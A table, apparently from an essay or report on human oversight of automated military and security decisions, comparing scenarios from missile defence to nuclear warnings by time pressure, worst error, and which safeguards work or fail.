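| Last-ditch defence against missiles or drones | Seconds, set by the enemy | Loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft, or of the crew | Advance limits and practice with false alarms | Pauses and second reviewers |
| Long-range air combat | Under a minute, set by the enemy | Loss of a civilian aircraft, or of the pilot | Training, clearer displays and advance limits on the drones | Pauses that outlast the threat |
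| Support for troops under fire | Minutes, set by the enemy | Deaths among civilians or the troops themselves | Staff who can answer at once, and an override with a later review | Fixed waiting times |
| Attack on a vehicle that may drive away | Minutes, set partly by the driver | Deaths of the wrong people, or a missed target | Spare reviewers, and no attack unless someone approves | Faster button presses |
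| Planned strike on a building | Hours or days, usually set by the attacker | Many civilian deaths | Pause points that require new evidence, and enough staff | Drugs, stimulation and brain interfaces |
| Attacks on people from a software-generated list | Usually set by the attacker | The same error repeated across many people | A cap, and enough reviewers who can see the intelligence | Advance approval of the whole list |
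| Repair of software under cyberattack | Minutes to a day, set by the attackers | An outage, usually reversible | Advance limits and a way to undo the repair | Human approval of every repair |
| Response to a nuclear warning | Minutes, set by the missiles and by policy | Catastrophe | Faster confirmation of the alarm, and forces that can survive waiting | Advance permission to launch |
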